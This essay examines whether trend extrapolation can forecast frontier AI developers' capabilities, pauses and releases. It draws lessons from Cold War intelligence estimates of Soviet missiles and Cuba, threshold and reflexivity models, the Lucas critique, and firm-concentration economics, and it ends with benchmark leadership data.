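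Officials misjudged the new launchers because of a theory about Soviet intentions. Many Americans believed that a couple of hundred missiles would be enough to deter an attack, since that many could destroy an enemy's main cities, and they assumed the Soviets agreed. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (March 1963, State Department text) reported no sign of a Soviet attempt to "outstrip or even match" US numbers. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said much the same in public in 1965, but the Soviets later passed the American total.

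This case is awkward for critics of extrapolation, because officials erred by predicting a slowdown too early. In January 1968 they reported that the ICBM force had grown from 340 launchers to 720 in a year, and said that its growth would now slow. It did, but much later than they expected. A simple trend line might have been more accurate, depending on where it started. Adding 380 launchers a year gives about 2,500 by mid-1972, and growth by the same factor each year gives something like 25,000, while Wohlstetter's chart puts the real number below 1,600. A straight line from the roughly 200 launchers of 1965 gives about 1,800. That error is smaller than the officials' average error, but nobody in 1968 could have known which line to choose.

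Wohlstetter was arguing against the political claim that the Pentagon always exaggerates. An article in The New York Review of Books replied that Soviet forces had seldom turned out larger than the worst case and that experts had usually overestimated the danger. Wohlstetter's table refutes this for the forecasts of the 1960s, but the article's claim fits the next decade better. By the mid-1970s the Soviets had caught up with an American ICBM force of about 2,200 warheads and were adding about 500 a year. Ten more years at that pace would have brought them to roughly 7,000. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) cites intelligence projections of as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, which assumed a large acceleration, and concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force could do.

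American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs ran too high around 1960, too low in the 1960s and too high again in the 1970s. An agency that had measured its bias in one decade and corrected for it would have made the next decade's forecasts worse. Wohlstetter suspects that each public embarrassment pushed officials towards the opposite mistake.

### Cuba, September 1962

In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships were bringing large quantities of arms to Cuba, and President Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether nuclear missiles would follow. This was a yes-or-no question, unlike a missile count, which is a running total. At first some analysts saw nothing unusual in the shipments. According to a post-mortem held by the National Security Archive, the Defense Intelligence Agency still thought on 29 August that the shipping probably reflected planned increases in trade.

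In a joint estimate issued on 19 September, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets were sending arms to protect Castro's government from an American attack. They granted that medium- and intermediate-range missiles on the island would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but they thought even a submarine base was more likely. Installing missiles would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would mean taking much more risk than Moscow had taken before. A cable from the day before, *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, gives the other part of the reasoning, that missiles were unlikely because they might provoke the United States to intervene.

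Twenty-five days later an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

The analysts who ruled out Soviet missiles in Cuba relied partly on precedent, but they also tried to reason as a Soviet leader would, and that reasoning failed too. People often describe the episode as a simple failure of extrapolation. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, a recent restatement of the critique, Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, says the analysts ruled out the missiles because the Soviets had never done anything like it. He warns that an AI system trained on historical data would tend to make the same error. The analysts' failure to reason as a Soviet leader would should also worry anyone who hopes to replace trend lines with models of what each actor wants.

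By the time the estimators wrote, the question was no longer a mystery because, as Kent acknowledges, Moscow had made its decision months earlier. Heitchue (2022) dates the planning to the spring of 1962, while State Department records show that American officials writing that October thought it must have begun at least a year before. The Soviets protected the secret well. Heitchue describes a small group of senior officials who carried every message by hand and named the operation Anadyr, after a town in the Russian far north, to mislead their own people. American collection was also poor. Brenner notes that no U-2 flew over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Keeley, 2022) shows that the first credible report of missiles from a human source circulated on 21 September, two days after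 the estimate.

Brenner also cites what intelligence scholars call Handel's paradox, which holds that the riskier a move looks, the less a rival expects it, and the surprise makes it less risky. If so, a confident forecast that nobody would dare to try a move can make it more attractive.

### Kent's defence

Kent accepted that the estimate was wrong but thought that no process could reliably have got it right. He first defended it by pointing to the evidence available at the time. The agencies collected more than a thousand reports from human observers in the six months before the photographs. A later internal review found eight that might have pointed to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made the estimators stop and reconsider, but none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also proved ground observers wrong many times.

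Without direct evidence, the estimators relied on what usually makes a foreign leader predictable. Kent's conditions are that the leader is in his right mind, has to discuss the decision with others, understands his country's traditional interests, and is well informed. Such a leader has few sensible options, and Kent says that hundreds of estimates had been right for this reason. But an analyst who predicts a leader's best option will be wrong when the leader makes a mistake, as Kent argues Khrushchev did in Cuba. The estimators had judged correctly that the United States would not tolerate the missiles, and Khrushchev found this out by 28 October.

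He also defends the decision to make a prediction at all. Analysts could have listed everything the Soviets might do, which would have been no use to planners. They could have assumed the worst, but officials who hear too many false alarms either stop listening or take some drastic step. These are fair objections to a forecaster who says only that anything could happen.

Forty-three years later, another CIA author, Michael Smith, replied in *The Perils of Analysis* (2007). He argues that the estimators missed Khrushchev's reason for gambling, which was that he expected the Americans not to dare attack once the missiles were ready to fire. The estimators had assumed that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro, and nobody seems to have checked. Smith thinks checking might have led Washington to tell the Soviets its position plainly, though he doubts this would have changed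 anyone's view of Khrushchev.

Smith's argument is stronger, largely because Kent admits that the estimators correctly identified the Soviet aim of deterring an American attack on Cuba but never asked whether Moscow might see long-range missiles as a stronger way to do it. Kent also guessed in 1964 that the Soviets had thought American resolve was weakening, but Smith cites later historical work suggesting that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and feared an invasion. Kent bristled at critics who told him to see the world through Soviet eyes, which he called the first rule of the trade, but he and his experts apparently misread the Soviet view.

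John McCone, the CIA's director, did expect the missiles. He told a group of senior officials so on 10 August and held to his view despite Kent's opposition. A single outcome doesn't show that McCone's method was better or that Kent's was bad. If the evidence justified a 10 per cent chance of missiles, even a careful forecaster would have been surprised. *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, the CIA's collection of Kent's essays, nevertheless ranks the estimate among the worst blunders in the history of American intelligence.

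### From governments to AI companies

An AI company is easier to study than the Kremlin was. Listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta tell investors roughly how much they plan to spend. The leading developers publish rules for releasing or holding back models, and they usually document a model's tests when they launch it. Staff move between companies and know how their old employers make decisions. Forecasters can also learn from the 44 major launches that Amar Ujala counted, far more events than Kent had in Soviet missile deployments abroad.

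Outsiders still seldom know how strong a company's unreleased models are or what it would do if a rival moved first. A few executives may make the decision, so Kent's condition that a leader can't decide alone is less likely to hold. Companies also have reasons to mislead, much as Khrushchev did. They may want investors and customers to think they are further ahead than they are, and rivals to know as little as possible about their next launch.

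The distinction intelligence analysts draw between capability and intention applies almost unchanged to AI developers, as Anthropic's split between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 shows. Because a company is unlikely to restrict a model for dangers it plainly doesn't pose, forecasters can still use a capability curve to estimate when a restriction becomes possible, but not whether one will follow.

Secrets and mysteries also require different work. A few days before the November launch, Anthropic had presumably decided who could use Mythos 5.2, so a reporter with a good source could have found out. Whether Anthropic will restrict a model it has not yet trained is a mystery, and a source inside the company could report only what people there currently expect. Published policies fall in between. They are better evidence than silence, as Soviet doctrine was, but they record what a company intended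 when it wrote them, and the company can change them.

Forecasters of AI are probably as prone to mirror-imaging as Kent's colleagues were. A safety researcher may assume that executives fear a dangerous capability as much as the researcher does, while an investor may assume that executives think only about revenue. Smith's advice to write down the assumption and look for evidence against it is useful here because it takes little effort. Bobby W. similarly recommends conditional statements, which predict an action and name the circumstances that have to hold. These habits don't guarantee better forecasts, but they make it easier to see why a forecast failed.

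Companies also respond to one another, and Cold War estimators handled this kind of interaction badly. In the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on its analysis of the Soviet Union, a contributor complains that estimators almost always treated Soviet plans as fixed, though those plans depended partly on U.S. actions, including those prompted by the estimates themselves. Brenner makes the same point about businesses. When Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launch flagships within ten days, extrapolating from past release dates can't show whether one hurried because of another or the timing was a coincidence.

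The suggestion that breaks cannot be forecast at all is the weakest part of the critique. The critics know the famous surprises well but say much less about how often breaks happen, which a forecaster needs to know. The critique is also not an argument against using trend lines over short periods, since Bobby W. says outright that analysts do well over those periods.

But the success of extrapolation depends less on the length of the forecast than on whether the decision has already been made and its results can be seen. The Cuba estimate failed within a month, while the estimates of half-built launchers held up for a year and a half or more because the Soviets had already committed themselves and the Americans could see the work. For AI companies, this suggests that a forecaster can project computing capacity for about as long as it takes to finish the data centres now under construction.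 The terms of a product launch are harder to project because they may depend on a meeting next week.

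## The critique from complex-systems research

Most of the intelligence critique is about bad habits that a careful analyst can try to break. Complex-systems researchers go further, arguing that companies and governments change as they respond to one another, so even a careful analyst can't project their past behaviour forward as if it were fixed.

### Planets, missiles and states

Kerbel, a CIA analyst, made this argument to his colleagues in 2004. Planets and ballistic missiles keep the same basic behaviour when they interact with other objects, so someone who understands each part can predict the whole. But states adapt to what other states do, and an analyst who studies them one at a time will miss this.

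Kerbel thinks the word "trajectory" brings an assumption from physics into the analysis of countries. In physics it describes smooth, continuous motion, so an analyst who writes that China is on a trajectory of rapid growth has assumed the smoothness without arguing for it. Such an analyst usually isolates a single trend from other things that might have changed it, and attaches a chain of causes and effects that leads from the trend to a conclusion about the whole country.

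Kerbel's test case is the American debate about China. One camp extended China's economic growth and concluded that the country would become a world power and a rival to the United States. Kerbel points out that a pessimist could have extended the same growth and concluded that it would raise expectations the government would fail to meet, and that the resulting unrest would end in turmoil or even collapse. Forecasters split similarly over China's entry to the World Trade Organization. Some expected it to cause unemployment and demands for political change, while others expected the extra growth to make the government more secure. Kerbel attributes these disagreements to straight-line thinking, which leads people to make a single confident forecast, and to ideology, culture and self-interest, which largely determine which forecast they make.

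China's economy kept growing fast for years after Kerbel wrote, and the Communist Party stayed in power, so extending the growth line would have worked rather well. The example better supports the narrower claim that people can agree on a trend and still disagree about how anyone will respond to it. Two forecasters could accept the same METR time horizon for the end of 2027, but one might expect developers to restrict their models more as the models become more dangerous, while the other might expect them to release sooner because rivals will have something just as good.

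The physics also supports Kerbel's argument less than Kerbel suggests. The equations for planetary motion are strictly nonlinear, because gravity weakens with the square of distance, yet astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. Planets are easy to predict partly because they don't learn, plan or respond to forecasts. Kerbel's argument therefore depends much more on adaptation than on nonlinearity.

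### Actions that change their own conditions

The political scientist Robert Jervis gives a fuller account of this adaptation in *System Effects* (1997). He argues that unintended consequences are unavoidable in a connected world, and that the total effect of what people do isn't the sum of their separate actions. Monteiro (2012), in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, sums up the book in the maxim "we can never do merely one thing".

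An essay by Jervis in the collection *Coping with the Bounds* includes several cases of people who projected a trend correctly but still made the wrong decision. In 1917 German planners estimated how much British shipping their submarines would have to sink to drive Britain out of the war, and the submarines sank more than that. But the planners had wrongly treated British endurance as a constant. The campaign also brought the United States into the war, and the British tolerated shortages that might otherwise have broken their will because they knew that help would come if they held out.

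Argentina's leaders made a similar mistake before they seized the Falkland Islands. They could see that Britain's naval presence was declining and that many countries supported Argentina's claim, and they planned as if both conditions would outlast the invasion. But the invasion united British opinion against accepting a humiliation and shifted other countries' attention from colonialism to the use of force.

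In Vietnam, the US Air Force stopped patrolling parts of the North's supply lines after reconnaissance found far fewer targets there. Traffic returned once the patrols ended. The patrols had caused the drop in targets, so the low count was a poor basis for predicting traffic without them. A forecaster could make the same error with AI by assuming that misuse incidents will stay rare after a developer relaxes the safeguards that kept them rare.

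An economist's review of *System Effects* points out that even when all the relationships in a system are linear, indirect effects can reverse the sign of a direct one. Suppose a developer adds four weeks of safety testing before a release, and a rival that sees an opportunity cuts its own testing by one and a half weeks for every week the first company adds. The rival cuts six weeks, and total testing falls by two. A forecaster who looked only at the first company's announcement would have expected total testing to rise by four weeks.

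### Nearly identical groups, opposite outcomes

Jervis chose his cases knowing how each one ended. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) instead presents a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model covers yes-or-no decisions whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people make the same choice, such as joining a strike or leaving a boring lecture.

His main example is a riot. One hundred people stand in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

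If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then:

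r(t+1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are close together, very few people riot. As they spread out, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. He found no obvious sociological reason for a jump at that point, which comes entirely from how the individual choices add up.

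The same arithmetic applies to AI companies. The table illustrates it with five imaginary developers deciding whether to pause, and their thresholds are invented.

| Number of others each developer needs to see pause | Average threshold | Developers that pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The first two groups differ only in that one company wants to see two others pause instead of one. The third group is the most willing, since every company would pause as soon as a single rival did, but none of them pauses because none will go first. Even a forecaster who interviewed all five chief executives in each group and correctly measured their average willingness could have ranked the groups in the wrong order.

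Suppose instead that each developer is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 4. All five then pause in 41 per cent of cases, and none pauses in 33 per cent. The average number that pause is about 2.5, but two or three pause in only 13 per cent of cases, so a forecaster could honestly state these odds but would be unwise to forecast the average. Granovetter did a similar calculation for crowds that form at random in a large city with evenly spread thresholds. He found that about half the crowds would produce no rioters or one, although everyone would riot in a crowd whose thresholds exactly matched the city's.

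The outcome also depends on whose actions influence each person. Granovetter and his colleagues ran simulations in which friends had more influence than strangers. In the crowd that had previously produced 100 rioters, the most common result became a single rioter for most of the settings they tried. The crowd that had produced one rioter changed much less, rarely producing more than five or ten. AI developers presumably don't weigh all their rivals equally either, so a forecaster would need to know which rivals' pauses each company would take seriously.

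Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, challenge Granovetter's assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. They gave each person a small chance of acting out of character, with an average error rate of 3 per cent. They tested groups of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve, set at the point where the expected size of the riot jumps. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of the riots reached nearly everyone. With the errors, all of them did within about 25 steps. A little randomness in individuals made the group more predictable, because someone eventually acted before their threshold was met and set off others who had been waiting for one more person to join.

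Errors narrow the spread of outcomes much less in small groups. With ten people, the typical spread was still 21 percentage points after 100 steps, compared with 27 points without errors. Groups of ten have fewer chances for a lucky mistake and bigger gaps between thresholds. Five developers would presumably be at least as hard to predict, although Macy and Evtushenko did not test a group that small.

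Both papers are about what could happen. Granovetter didn't test the model on real riots, and nobody outside an AI company can observe its threshold, if it has one. Companies can also make deals, which people in the model can't. In the second row of the table, the two developers with a threshold of 2 could agree to pause together. Each would then see two others pausing, and the remaining two would follow, so the cascade that had stopped at one company would reach all five.

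### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast could have the same effect as a deal. Suppose the five developers in the second row all trust one forecaster and act on the forecast. If the forecaster predicts that one company will pause, one does, but if the prediction is that all five will, they all do, because each expects the other four to pause. Either forecast would be correct, and knowing the companies' preferences wouldn't tell the forecaster which one to publish.

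A simple equation makes this kind of reflexivity easier to reason about:

outcome = a + b · forecast

Here a is the outcome when the forecast is zero, and b measures how strongly people respond to the forecast. A self-consistent forecast is one that comes true after people have reacted to it. Setting the outcome equal to the forecast gives its value, a/(1 − b). In the table, a = 10, and the forecaster first publishes 10, then publishes each outcome as the next forecast.

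| b | Self-consistent forecast | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, approaching 20 |
| −0.5 | about 6.7 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, approaching 6.7 |
| −1 | 5 | 10, 0, 10, 0, without settling |
| 1 | none | 10, 20, 30, 40, without limit |

When b is positive, people push the outcome towards the forecast. For example, a forecast of rapid progress might persuade investors to fund it. When b is negative, people push the outcome away from the forecast. A forecast that attackers will misuse a new model may persuade the developer to restrict the model, and if that prevents the misuse, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful.

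Public forecasts can be accurate despite reflexivity. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that if someone could predict an outcome correctly in private, a correct public forecast also exists under fairly mild conditions: the outcome must stay within fixed limits and respond to the forecast without jumps. The case of b = 1 fails because the outcome has no limits. If it could never exceed 100, a forecast of 100 would come true.

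The condition about jumps is harder to meet for a company's yes-or-no choices. A developer that wants to surprise its rivals might decide to ship a model this month if, and only if, a trusted forecaster publicly says it won't. No public yes-or-no forecast can then be correct, although the forecaster could still make a correct one privately. Publishing a probability may solve the problem. If the developer's chance of shipping falls steadily from 100 per cent to zero as the published probability rises from zero to 100 per cent, a forecast of 50 per cent is correct.

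Computer scientists have studied the updating process in detail, because a company that uses a model to approve loans or select content changes the behaviour it is trying to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) analyses what happens when someone repeatedly fits a model, acts on its predictions and refits it on the new data. A model is performatively stable if refitting it on the data that result from its use leaves it unchanged. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a stable model's predictions as calibrated to the outcomes they cause instead of to past data.

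*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the condition under which repeated refitting is certain to reach a single stable point:

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. γ is the least amount by which the penalty for errors curves upwards, and β is the upper limit on how quickly the penalty's slope can change. For the equation in the table, with squared errors, γ and β are equal and ε is the absolute value of b. The condition then requires b to lie between −1 and 1, which matches the rows that settle down.

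Outside that range the forecaster has no such guarantee. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that refitting can end at different stable points depending on where it starts, much as the five developers could settle on one pause or five. Forecasts at a stable point may also be poor. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), repeated refitting converges on the model with the largest possible error once the model has changed the data. This can happen because each refit is fitted to the latest data without accounting for the possibility that a different model would have produced more predictable outcomes.

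These results apply most naturally to a bank that refits a model every month and sees thousands of loans. Someone forecasting AI pauses has only a handful of events, and how the companies respond may change between them. The theory also assumes that responses are smooth. But it does show that a forecaster needs to estimate whether b is positive or negative and how close it is to 1. With a = 10, raising b from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the self-consistent forecast from 100 to 200. If nobody at the companies reads the forecast, b is roughly zero and the forecaster can ignore the problem.

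### When the rule changes

A trend can also fail because the people behind it adopt a new rule. The economist Robert Lucas raised this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists had used estimates of how people behaved under past policies to predict the effects of new ones. Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect. If the policy changes, the behaviour may change too, and the old estimate no longer applies.

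The usual example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. For some years, unemployment had been lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could raise employment by accepting more inflation. But workers and companies came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices, and much of the benefit disappeared. Goodhart's law began as a similar observation. Sarma and colleagues note that the British economist Charles Goodhart was describing statistical regularities that tend to collapse when policymakers put pressure on them.

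Suppose, for example, that an AI developer requires two weeks of testing for every point a new model scores on a risk scale. Three models score 2, 3 and 5 and are tested for 4, 6 and 10 weeks, and a forecaster fits a line that matches all three exactly. The developer then halves the requirement to one week per point. Its next model scores 6, so the line predicts 12 weeks of testing, but the developer takes 6 weeks. More data from before the change wouldn't have helped, because the forecaster had already estimated the old rule perfectly.

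Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what constrains them, since these should stay the same when policy changes. This is reasonable, but a forecaster outside the company has to infer its motives from the same few decisions, and motives can change too. The critique also implies only that a regularity may fail. A small rule change may have little effect, and economists still disagree about how much the problem matters in practice.

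When a developer changes its published safety policy, as happened in 2026, AI forecasters have the advantage of seeing at once that its older decisions have become a weaker guide. Such a change is harder to notice when the company never wrote the rule down.

### Moore's law as a target

Reflexivity can hold a trend in place, although critics usually present it as a reason for trends to break. According to Sarma and colleagues, Moore's law began as an observation and then became a plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association's 1994 technology roadmap used it as a baseline, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate research and investment years ahead. Gordon Moore said in 1996 that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry recognises that a company that drops off the curve will fall behind.

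In the equation, an industry that builds whatever is forecast has *a* close to 0 and *b* close to 1. Almost any forecast that engineers can achieve is then self-consistent. The trend's accuracy would have little to do with the forecaster's insight, and it would last only as long as companies kept treating the curve as a target and could physically reach it.

It is hard to know how much the target contributed. Farmer and Lafond tested transistors, but they also tested polystyrene and Japanese beer, whose makers presumably had no comparable roadmap, so steady progress evidently doesn't require one. The target may still have kept chipmakers closer to the trend line than they would otherwise have been.

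Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts influence AI development in a similar way. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and lead governments to see regulation as urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. The companies that invest the most in AI are often those that make the boldest claims about when powerful systems will arrive. Their spending is not independent evidence for the claims, because the claims and the spending reinforce each other. A company may also invest heavily while doubting the forecast, because it can't risk letting a competitor get there first.

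Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they are likely to err in the same direction. This weakens any argument that several forecasts must be right because they agree. But the paper gives only the direction of these effects, not their size. If b is 0.1, published forecasts speed up AI investment unnoticeably, while at 0.9 they are one of its main causes. Nobody has measured b, and the argument that AI progress has become self-fulfilling requires a value much closer to 0.9.

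An industry target also works better for goals that companies can share, such as doubling a chip's performance or reaching a certain score on a test, than for one company's decisions. A published forecast that a rival will withhold its next model gives other companies nothing to build, and they may respond by hurrying their own releases.

### Replies to the complexity critique

Macy and Evtushenko's results for larger groups support the extrapolators' argument that unpredictable parts can add up to a predictable whole. With 1,000 people and a little individual randomness, every group reached full participation within about ten steps, although nobody could have predicted who would act when. Kerbel himself quotes the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to take a "crude look at the whole", which is arguably what a trend line for the entire AI industry provides. Kerbel's objection to taking one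 trend out of context applies more strongly to a forecaster who follows a single company.

Complexity researchers also use trend lines. J. Doyne Farmer, who became known for studying chaos, presumably understood that technologies develop in complicated economies, yet his tests with Lafond supported simple extrapolation.

Some of the critique's best examples also need less complexity theory than they seem to. In a generally admiring review of *System Effects*, Scott Page, an economist who works on complex systems, argues that Jervis blurs complexity theory with game theory, which already explains how people respond to one another and often predicts the outcome. Feedback alone doesn't make a system complex either, since anyone can predict which domino will fall next. Page suggests that perhaps 5 per cent of the problems in international relations are complex and 95 per cent are easy. The figures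 are a guess, but they are a useful reminder that problems involving several strategic actors are not all equally hard to predict.

Page thinks neither theory can predict exact outcomes in cases that never settle down, because people who notice a pattern usually exploit it, which changes the pattern. He repeats a colleague's question about whether complexity theory is "just a festival of bad metaphors" and reports that social scientists disagree emphatically about the answer. Jervis recommends ways to avoid disaster, such as acting indirectly or not relying on a single policy. Page objects that this advice contradicts Jervis's own argument, since it mostly assumes we know what will happen next.

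Kerbel recommends that analysts describe several possible futures, with the assumptions behind each and the signs that it is arriving, and that managers not press for a single answer when uncertainty is high. This is sensible advice for someone preparing for a crisis, but Kent's objection to listing every possibility applies here too. Kerbel admits that nonlinear thinking won't make states predictable and that linear tools remain necessary.

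Saying that the AI industry is complex therefore doesn't produce a forecast. To improve on the trend line, a critic has to say when a break from it is more likely than usual. *The Complexity of System Effects*, a later work, makes some progress on this. It argues that researchers can now better predict sets of likely outcomes, but warns that tipping points, networks and the field's other favoured concepts don't apply to every complex system. One of its examples is the US government's decision to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG but not Lehman Brothers. Three such cases would have given a forecaster little basis for fitting a trend.

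The models discussed above suggest some warning signs. A surprise pause should be more likely when several developers have said they would stop if others did, and one of them is undecided about stopping first. A forecast from past behaviour should be less reliable just after a company rewrites the policy that governed that behaviour. A critic could test these claims by publishing any such warnings each quarter and counting how often a break in the trend followed. If breaks came after 15 per cent of warnings and in only 5 per cent of other quarters, the warnings would be useful even though most were false alarms. Neither Kerbel's article nor Jervis's essay includes such a record, so their critique gives forecasters good reasons to widen their error bars around a developer's next decision, but no estimate of how much to widen them.

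## Whether a small number of developers makes trends less reliable

Only three to six developers work at the frontier of AI. Critics of extrapolation conclude that these firms' choices won't average out, as the behavior of thousands of drivers does for an insurer, so one chief executive's change of mind could alter the whole trend. Extrapolators reply that rivals would take over the customers, chips and researchers of any company that stopped.

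### Large firms in a national economy

Economists had a similar argument about business cycles. Suppose an economy has a million firms of equal size, and each one's output varies independently by 12 per cent a year. Good and bad years mostly cancel out, so total output varies by 12 per cent divided by the square root of a million, which is 0.012 per cent. Total output in real economies varies by around 1 per cent, so economists usually attributed business cycles to shocks that hit every firm at once, such as wars or changes in policy.

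In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Gabaix (2011) showed that independent shocks to firms average out much less when some firms are very large. On average, the 100 biggest American firms have sales worth 29 per cent of GDP. Given the actual sizes of firms in 2008, independent shocks of 12 per cent to each firm would make GDP vary by about 0.63 per cent. The United States has millions of firms, but an economy of roughly 360 equal firms would vary by the same amount.

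Gabaix took the growth of each of the top 100 firms, subtracted a common growth rate, and added up the results, weighting each by the firm's sales. This sum accounts for about a third of the yearly variation in GDP growth. Some of that third could come from common shocks that the subtraction missed, but Gabaix reports a similar result with more careful controls. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) use the same mechanism to help explain why smaller countries have more volatile economies.

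Gabaix's shocks include decisions by a chief executive or a research department, as well as strikes, which are perhaps the closest thing in the data to an AI company's pause. Firms remain exposed to these shocks as they grow. If Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, its percentage variation stays the same because the same management's mistakes affect the new ones. An AI company that doubles its data centres is in a similar position.

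### Imitation and replacement

Gabaix's basic formula assumes that firms' shocks are unrelated. AI developers watch one another closely, so a forecaster needs a version that allows their shocks to be related.

Let s be each firm's share of the total, σ the typical yearly variation of a single firm, and ρ the correlation between any two firms' choices. The total's growth is the sum of each firm's growth times its share. The variance of that sum has two parts. Each firm contributes s²σ² on its own, and these contributions add up to σ²H, where H is the sum of the squared shares. Each pair of firms also contributes ρσ² times the product of their shares, counted once in each order. Because the shares add up to 1, their squares and these products together also add up to 1, so the products alone come to 1 − H. Adding the two parts and taking the square root gives:

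volatility of the total = σ · √(H + ρ(1 − H))

When ρ is zero, this is Gabaix's result. With N equal firms, H is 1/N.

| Number of equal firms | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32σ | 0.50σ | 0.79σ |
| 10 | impossible | 0.32σ | 0.74σ |
| 100 | impossible | 0.10σ | 0.71σ |

The middle column supports the critics, since the total varies five times as much with four independent firms as with 100. Unequal shares increase the variation further, from 0.50σ to 0.72σ if one of the four firms has 70 per cent of the total and the other three have 10 per cent each.

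But the number of firms matters much less than ρ once firms copy one another. At ρ = 0.5, replacing four developers with 100 would reduce the volatility only from 0.79σ to 0.71σ, and no number of firms could bring it below σ√0.5. Negative correlations reduce volatility, but only small groups can have strong ones. The average correlation among 100 firms can't fall below about −0.01. Four equal firms could have ρ = −1/3, in which case they would offset one another perfectly and the total wouldn't vary.

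The dispute is therefore mostly about the sign of ρ, the correlation between developers' decisions. The critics are right to worry if developers tend to stop when a rival stops, which makes ρ positive. But if developers expand instead, ρ is negative, and four of them could produce a smoother total than ten independent ones would.

Firms can also move together without imitating each other. Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues argue in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2012) that links between suppliers and customers can turn small shocks into large ones, depending on the structure of the network. A fire at a factory that makes chips for every AI developer would set them all back. But a shared supplier can also make the correlation between developers (ρ) negative, because when chips are scarce, one developer's cancelled order lets another buy more.

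Extrapolators have a further reply, which I think most versions of the critics' argument overlook.

A forecaster who estimates yearly variation from the industry's past totals has already included the effect of having few firms. That effect raises K, the volatility term in Farmer and Lafond's formula, and widens the error band. Concentration makes the forecast less precise, but the stated error is wrong only if the firms' shares of the total change or the correlation between firms (ρ) changes. If developers that used to race agreed to slow down together, and ρ went from −0.2 to 0.5, volatility would rise to two and a half times its earlier level, and a forecaster could not have predicted the increase from past variation.

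### The best model's score

The formula applies to quantities that add up, such as the industry's spending or its stock of chips. Frontier capability is the score of the best model, which is a maximum. If the leading company stops, its last model is still there, so the frontier stands still until a rival passes it. From then on the frontier runs late by:

delay = lead / yearly rate of progress

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by only two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 166 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so two points equal about seven weeks of progress. If OpenAI had stopped just before Astra, a forecaster extending the trend would have been off by about that much.

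A rival did pass Astra on about that timescale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, 67 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts those two models at the top of the index.

The size of a lead also depends on the measure. On software engineering alone, Lee scores Fable 5.1 at 167 and OpenAI's model at 164, so the highest score would have been the same if OpenAI had halted development. Artificial Analysis (2026) found the two models tied on its own index of coding agents.

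The longer record is less reassuring than it first looks, because the leading model changed more often than the leading developer. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. At least six of the 17 were OpenAI models that replaced other OpenAI models, so the lead changed hands fewer than 17 times, although The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives that figure. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 together led for 194 days. Epoch's scores and release dates imply that between September 2024 and June 2026 Google interrupted OpenAI's lead twice, for about three weeks each time, and no other developer interrupted it for more than a day.

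How soon a rival catches up after the leader stops depends on how far behind it is, so the fast turnover doesn't show that rivals replace one another every seven weeks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it scored five points more than Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released a week earlier. At 14 points a year, closing that gap would take more than four months, yet Anthropic's Fable 5 came within 0.3 points after 47 days. Progress arrives in jumps, so dividing the gap by the yearly rate gives only a rough average. Epoch acknowledges that many of these gaps are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

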